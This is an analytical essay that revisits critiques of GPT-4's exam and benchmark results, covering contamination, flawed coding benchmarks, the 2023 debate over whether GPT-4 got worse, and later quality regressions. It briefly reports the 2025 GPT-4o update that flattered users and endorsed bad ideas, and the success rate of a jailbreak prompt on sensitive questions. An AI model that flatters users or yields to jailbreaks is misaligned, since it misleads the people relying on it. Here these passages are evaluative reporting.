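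OpenAI defended the results by saying that removing the flagged questions hardly changed the scores. On the LSAT, GPT-4 scored higher without them, 169 instead of 163. This is decent evidence that word-for-word copies weren't inflating the results, but weaker evidence about reworded copies, because any that the check missed would stay in the supposedly clean set and raise that score too.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the check misses in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, for items that pose the same problem as a benchmark question in other words or supply the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one match for 76% of Codeforces problems and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. GPT-4's check would have removed 6.5% of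 the Codeforces matches and 0.3% of the MBPP ones.

Spiesberger and colleagues then fine-tuned models on reworded copies of questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at roughly the natural rate of such copies, about 4 in every 10,000 training items. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on MuSR questions that the models had seen no copies of. In the team's broader experiments, such gains mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks. Narayanan and Kapoor had suggested something similar in a 2023 post. They wrote that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work, so having any exam questions in the training data could make a model seem more useful than it is. Spiesberger and colleagues didn't test law exams, and their Olmo model was small, but the mechanism is the same.

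The post's criticism of OpenAI's check held up, but its claim that less flaky methods were "readily available, such as embedding distances" was wrong. Embedding distances compare texts by meaning instead of spelling. Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings to find candidates, but they needed another LLM to decide which ones were real copies. Discarding everything above a similarity threshold, using an embedding model built for code, removed 0.2% of the MBPP copies.

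### Two scores that the post spared

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "the Codeforces results in the paper aren't affected by this", though they are commonly misread as accusing OpenAI of inflating its published Codeforces score. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on ten recent contests. Even with ten attempts at each problem, GPT-4 earned a rating of 392, below the 5th percentile of contestants, and it solved no problems in about half of OpenAI's simulated contests.

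In an AI Snake Oil footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor made the bar exam the one exception to their suspicions about memorization. OpenAI had mentioned help from outside collaborators, which, they wrote, "implies they conducted a fresh exam". It is therefore also a misreading to say they claimed GPT-4 had memorized the bar exam.

The footnote's inference was too generous, and it was wrong for at least the multiple-choice half of the bar exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, reports that those questions, which make up half the marks, were official ones that the National Conference of Bar Examiners had already released. OpenAI's check found none of them in the training data, but it could have missed reworded copies. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) were more careful, saying of the legal and medical exams that "we can't be sure".

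Martínez's main complaint was about whom OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with, not about contamination. The examiners publish no percentiles for this exam, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. The best match he could find was a chart from the February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, so the February group is weak.

| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile, whole exam | Essays only |
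|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | about 69th |
| July test takers | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time test takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th to 48th | about 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume a bell-shaped distribution of scores. Martínez also doubted the essay marks, because the graders had no official rubric and no training as bar examiners. But when he reran the multiple-choice section, GPT-4 got 75.6% of answers right, against the original 75.7%. It was fair to say that GPT-4 passed the bar exam, although "top 10%" was misleading. Its total of 298 was 28 points above the usual pass mark, and Martínez didn't dispute that it passed.

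### From a rating of 392 to a perfect score

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that GPT-4 could do so well on exams, despite doing so badly on new programming problems, because it had seen many similar exam questions. This let it "get away with a much shallower level of reasoning" than a person needs.

One piece of their evidence was already out of date. They cited a business school question that ChatGPT got wrong after Melanie Mitchell reworded it, but ChatGPT was running GPT-3.5 at the time. A reader commented under the post that GPT-4 had answered the reworded question correctly every time in a quick trial. GPT-4's failure on recent Codeforces problems was much better evidence.

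New contest problems are a good test of the explanation, since a model can't have memorized their solutions. By 2025 the results were very different. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) lists where a reasoning model would have placed in that year's Codeforces rounds, including 12th out of 8,536 in one and first out of 21,249 in an easier one. Those rounds were months old when the paper appeared, so some contamination is possible. Contamination is much less likely for the 2025 finals of the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, because the problems were new. The Decoder (2025), in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, reported that OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. The best human team solved 11.

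Contest problems do resemble one another, and training on thousands of them teaches the tricks of the genre, but human contestants prepare the same way and nobody calls their reasoning shallow. The open mathematical problems that AI has since solved are even harder to explain this way, because there was no solution to remember. Much of the change probably comes from training on checkable answers, which developers took up after GPT-4. The "shallow reasoning" explanation was right about GPT-4 but is now out of date.

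### The benchmark that OpenAI abandoned

Contamination remained a problem even as models got better at reasoning. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from 12 public Python projects. A model gets the project's code and a description of the bug, and succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests. Developers soon treated the score as a standard measure of programming ability.

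In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to test what three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a task's ID number. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, whereas in 2023 it had concluded that contamination had very little effect on GPT-4's exam results.

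The benchmark had faulty tasks as well as contamination. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had serious faults, such as tests that rejected correct fixes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in its guide *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found less contamination. It withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 and estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The post's warning about contamination held up, and if anything it understated how many other ways a benchmark can go wrong.

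Even a sound test can measure the wrong thing. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed AI-written repairs that had passed the automatic tests and would have rejected many of them. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, so the newest ones may do better. The post's point about construct validity also applies to this test, which was designed for AI, because passing it doesn't mean the person responsible for the code would accept the repair.

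### Exams and professional work

Narayanan and Kapoor varied in how strongly they discounted exam scores as evidence of how a model would do at work. In the body of the post, they wrote that the results "tell us very little" about how it would handle a professional's real problems. In the subtitle they called human benchmarks "meaningless for bots", and in the October talk they said that such exams "tell us almost nothing".

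They asked for measurements of real professional tasks, and several now exist. OpenAI introduced one, GDPval, in September 2025. Experts in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, and reviewers compared the models' output with a professional's without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 that December. Models that do better on exams have also tended to do better on tasks like these, so it was wrong to call the exam scores "meaningless".

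GDPval's tasks, however, are more neatly specified than most work. Epoch AI tried models on jobs its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where the model has to gather the context itself. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. They attribute the gap between benchmarks and work partly to developers training models to the test and partly to benchmarks favoring whatever is easy to grade. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models and found that none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that led its index of benchmark results. Epoch is one small organization judging by its own standards, but the milder claim, that an exam score is a poor guide to how well a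 model will do a real job, held up.

Narayanan and Kapoor also called for studies of professionals using AI, which was probably the best advice in the post. Becker and colleagues (2025) ran one for METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They took 246 real tasks from 16 experienced programmers and randomly chose the ones on which AI was allowed. Those tasks took 19% longer, a slowdown that no exam score or benchmark would have revealed. The programmers thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

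The slowdown finding applies to early 2025. METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested a speed-up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because many programmers were no longer willing to do some of their tasks without AI. Their reluctance may also be a sign of how useful the tools had become.

### Whether AI has replaced professionals

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the post that "the idea that ChatGPT can replace professionals remains far-fetched". This was correct about the ChatGPT of March 2023, and it made no prediction about later models. But they supported it with a historical argument that does have implications for the future: of 270 jobs in the 1950 US census, automation had eliminated only one, elevator operator.

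A profession can stop hiring beginners, or shrink by half, without being eliminated. The Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found something of this kind in their August 2026 study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The gap does not prove that AI did those young people's work, since employers may have cut back for other reasons or in anticipation of what AI might do later.

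Showing that AI can do a professional's tasks is easier than showing that it can do the job. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, judged Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He added that this leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. The remark about replacing professionals has held up through 2026 if it is read as being about jobs rather than tasks, because no profession has disappeared and Epoch's models still fall short of its staff.

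Whether "far-fetched" was right is a separate question. In an earlier experiment, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task he gave it. Hong and colleagues report that he forecast this would change by the end of the decade.

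## Whether GPT-4 got worse, July 2023

By mid-2023 many regular users were convinced that ChatGPT had got worse. DW quoted one who was getting "too vague or dumb answers" and suspected a ploy to sell subscriptions. Peter Welinder, a vice president at OpenAI, replied that "we haven't made GPT-4 dumber. Quite the opposite", according to SiliconANGLE's *Research paper suggests OpenAI’s GPT-4 may have become less accurate* (2023). On 18 July three computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley published a study that seemed to prove the users right. One of them, James Zou, told VentureBeat that such complaints were the whole reason for the study.

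*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on four tasks: recognizing prime numbers, handling sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. A snapshot is a dated, frozen version of a model that developers can keep calling through OpenAI's API, the interface other programs use.

Many people repeated that GPT-4's accuracy on the primes had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and that the share of its programs that were "directly executable" had fallen from 52% to 10%. Few mentioned that GPT-3.5's accuracy on the primes had risen from 7.4% to 86.8%, that GPT-4 did slightly better on the puzzles in June, or that a popular prompt for getting around its safety rules worked on 31% of sensitive questions, down from 78%.

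Digital Trends reproduced a Twitter post that called the June version "objectively worse". Confino (2023) wrote in Fortune's *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple...* that the researchers had repeatedly asked about one number, 17,077. They had actually asked about 500 different numbers. Zou was more careful, and told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general. But the press was not solely to blame for the misreading, since Zou and his co-authors had written that performance on some tasks had "gotten substantially worse over time".

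### The reply

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) called the popular interpretation "a vast oversimplification". Their main finding was that all 500 test numbers were prime. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%. On an even mix of primes and composites, both score 50%. A change in the model's default answer from "prime" to "composite" could therefore by itself explain the drop from 97.6% to 2.4%.

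The numbers came from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which deliberately used only primes. The paper studied how models justify wrong answers, and a model that calls a prime composite has to invent a factor to justify that answer. Because the set contained no composites, it was a poor test of whether a model can tell primes from composites.

Narayanan and Kapoor then tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime", the June one nearly always guessed "composite", and GPT-3.5 had flipped the other way. They concluded that "all four models are equally awful". The models would list the divisors to check, then give an answer without checking them.

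They objected to the code test because the June GPT-4 had wrapped its programs in extra text, so that "the newer model's attempt to be more helpful counted against it". They also wrote that Chen and colleagues "don't evaluate the correctness of the code", which was wrong. Even in the first version of the paper, a program counted as directly executable only if it passed the tests on LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be*, a summary for AI practitioners, repeated the mistake. The real flaw was that the measure combined correctness with formatting, so nobody could tell which had changed.

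Both objections relied on a distinction between capability, what a model can do under some prompt, and behaviour, what it does under a given one. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 answered that 10,733 was not prime because it equalled 3 × 3,577. Asked in a fresh session whether 10,733 was divisible by 3, it correctly answered no, so it could do the check that the first prompt hadn't led it to do.

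In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the paper gave no evidence of lost capability. They did not deny that GPT-4 had changed, although people sometimes remember the reply that way. They wrote that fine-tuning could cause "drastic behavior changes on some tasks", and that these could break products built on the model. They also granted that it was "little comfort" to a frustrated user to hear that the ability was still in the model somewhere.

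### Why the drop survived the correction

Two weeks after the first version, Chen and colleagues issued a revision that cited the newsletter and added 500 composite numbers of their own. GPT-4's score still fell, from 84% to 51%. If all four models were equally awful, they should all have scored about 50%. The same figures appear in a workshop paper by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, and in the journal version in Harvard Data Science Review, whose publication Price (2024) announced in *Journal Article*.

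The two teams chose their composites differently. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes in the same range and excluded any with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Only about 5% of the composites in that range meet both conditions.

About 67% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and everything else prime would get every prime right and 67% of the composites. On a balanced set, this shortcut would give a score of about 84%, the same as GPT-4's in March.

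The table shows how each model must have done on the composite numbers, assuming it scored the same on the primes in both versions of the paper.

| | Primes | Balanced set | Implied score on composites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 84.0% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 51.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 7.4% | 49.6% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 76.2% | 65.6% |
| Last-digit rule | 100% | 83.7% | 67.4% |

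The published transcripts also suggest that GPT-4 was using the last-digit rule, which the match alone doesn't prove. In March, GPT-4 correctly rejected 16,450 as prime because it is even and 9,175 because it is divisible by 5. For 4,323, it calculated that dividing by 3 gives 1,441 and dividing by 11 gives 393. Both divisions are exact, but it wrote "with a remainder" after each and called the number prime.

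"Equally awful" was accurate for the numbers Narayanan and Kapoor tested, which had no small factors, but not for numbers in general. On ordinary numbers, the March GPT-4 could tell some composites from primes, while the June version, given the same prompt, called nearly everything composite. The 84% score is still poor evidence that GPT-4 was ever good at identifying primes.

### What happened when the working disappeared

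Chen and colleagues had asked the models to "think step by step", because models usually do better on such problems when they write out their working. In March GPT-4 wrote out its steps, and its answers averaged 821 characters. In June they averaged 3.8 characters, about the length of a bracketed yes or no. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change but put it in their methodological notes, because they thought the written steps contributed little to the answers.

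Whether the model wrote out its working deserved more weight. An LLM does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, and Zhang and colleagues argue that testing whether a large number is prime takes more than that. A model that answers immediately has to guess, while one that writes out its working can at least try dividing the number by possible factors.

The revised paper has a better test of whether the steps did anything. Chen and colleagues asked how many "happy" numbers lay in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The right answer could be anything from 0 to 4, so defaulting to "yes" or "no" couldn't help.

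| GPT-4 | Without "think step by step" | With it |
|---|---|---|
| March | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| June | 32.0% | 35.2% |

In June, GPT-4 answered 1 about three-quarters of the time. The right answer was 1 for about a third of the questions, so always answering 1 would have scored nearly as well. The March version can't have scored 83.6% by guessing, which makes it hard to accept Kapoor's statement to Scientific American that August that such a model is "just mimicking reasoning, rather than actually performing that reasoning".

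The results on happy numbers don't show a loss of capability either. When neither version was told to show its working, the June version did slightly better than the March one. By June that instruction no longer had much effect, which is a change in behaviour. Neither team's published tests show whether another prompt would have brought the working back. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor said that "slightly different prompts" were needed to elicit the capability, but they had not tried any in the post.

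The best evidence for AI Snake Oil's view comes from Chen and colleagues' own corrected code results. The June GPT-4 had put Markdown markers, which tell a web page to display text as code, before and after its programs. When Chen and colleagues stripped out everything except the code, the June model's success rate was 70%, up from 52% in March. On 50 easy problems, that is a difference of nine programs, which is modest evidence of improvement and certainly not a decline. Chen and colleagues replied that the prompt had asked for "the code only", and that the June model had not followed that instruction. That is a fair complaint from anyone who feeds a model's output straight into another program.

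Narayanan and Kapoor's heading, "No evidence of capability degradation", therefore held up. Their suggestion that the behaviour change was "specific to the quirks of the authors' evaluation" did not, because a new task, happy numbers, avoided the flaw of testing only primes and still showed a larger drop than the balanced set of primes.

### Where capabilities come from

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in their reply that chatbots "acquire their capabilities through pre-training", which companies never repeat on a large model because it costs too much. Fine-tuning happens often, they wrote, and can "both elicit and suppress capabilities". They concluded that one should expect a model's capabilities "to stay largely the same over time".

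Reasoning models cast doubt on this. Developers make them using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a method that OpenAI's o1 made prominent. DeepSeek's R1-Zero helps isolate the effect of this training because the company applied it directly to a pre-trained model, without other fine-tuning first. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that the model's first-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

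Researchers disagree about whether such training adds an ability or draws out one the model already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and then overtook them.

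Much depends on how many attempts are fair. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 1% and *k* at 256, that comes to about 92%. By this measure, a model that fails 99 times out of 100 counts as having the capability. The measure is reasonable if a program can pick out the correct answer, as tests can for code, but it is little use to someone who asks once and can't check the answer.

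Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can go further. Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* (2025) that after much longer training, their model solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Neubig and Yue tried to reconcile the two sides using small models and artificial problems, which let them control everything the models had seen. In their experiments, reinforcement learning added new ability when pre-training had left room for improvement and the problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Otherwise, it mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do.

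That seems the most plausible answer, and it leaves pre-training with a large role. But Narayanan and Kapoor's theory led them to expect that a model's capabilities would stay largely the same through later training. That was right at the time but no longer holds, because later training can now take a model from rarely solving a kind of problem to usually solving it.

### Later complaints, and a cause the reply left out

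The warning about products held up. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined but asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in "undocumented and mysterious ways every few months".

Snapshots were meant to be the remedy, but Narayanan and Kapoor objected that OpenAI kept them for only a few months. They were right at the time, but that same week OpenAI extended support for the March snapshots until at least June 2024. Many developers instead use names that point to whatever model is current. In March 2025 Willison called one of these, chatgpt-4o-latest, risky to build on because it tended to change without warning. OpenAI still offers such names. In its *Changelog* for June 2026, it records an update to chat-latest, which follows the model in ChatGPT, and confusingly calls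 it a "snapshot".

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the reward that limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests, though some expert testers had felt that something was off. Narayanan and Kapoor described this kind of accident, in which fine-tuning for one purpose drastically affects something else.

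Users complained through August and early September 2025 that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse, and many suspected the company of cutting costs. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load, and blamed three bugs in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could make the software exclude the most likely next word. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had failed to detect the problems users were reporting.

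In April 2026, Anthropic reported a third kind of cause, after weeks of complaints about its programming tool, Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to a lower default for how long the model reasoned, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be brief. The model itself had not changed, and developers who called it directly through the API were unaffected.

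Narayanan and Kapoor considered three explanations for the complaints of 2023: deliberate cost-cutting, for which they saw no evidence in the paper; users noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off; and behaviour drift from fine-tuning. They didn't mention faults in serving the model or changes to the product around it. Either can make answers worse without any change to the model, and a serving fault can affect even a frozen snapshot.

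Nobody has shown that this happened to GPT-4 in 2023. But neither team's tests could have detected it, because both used snapshots through the API, while many of the complaints came from people using the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI controlled the settings and hidden instructions. The novelty explanation, which Willison also favoured, may still be right about that summer. It is a riskier first guess now, because users noticed real faults in 2025 and again in 2026 before the company had explained them.
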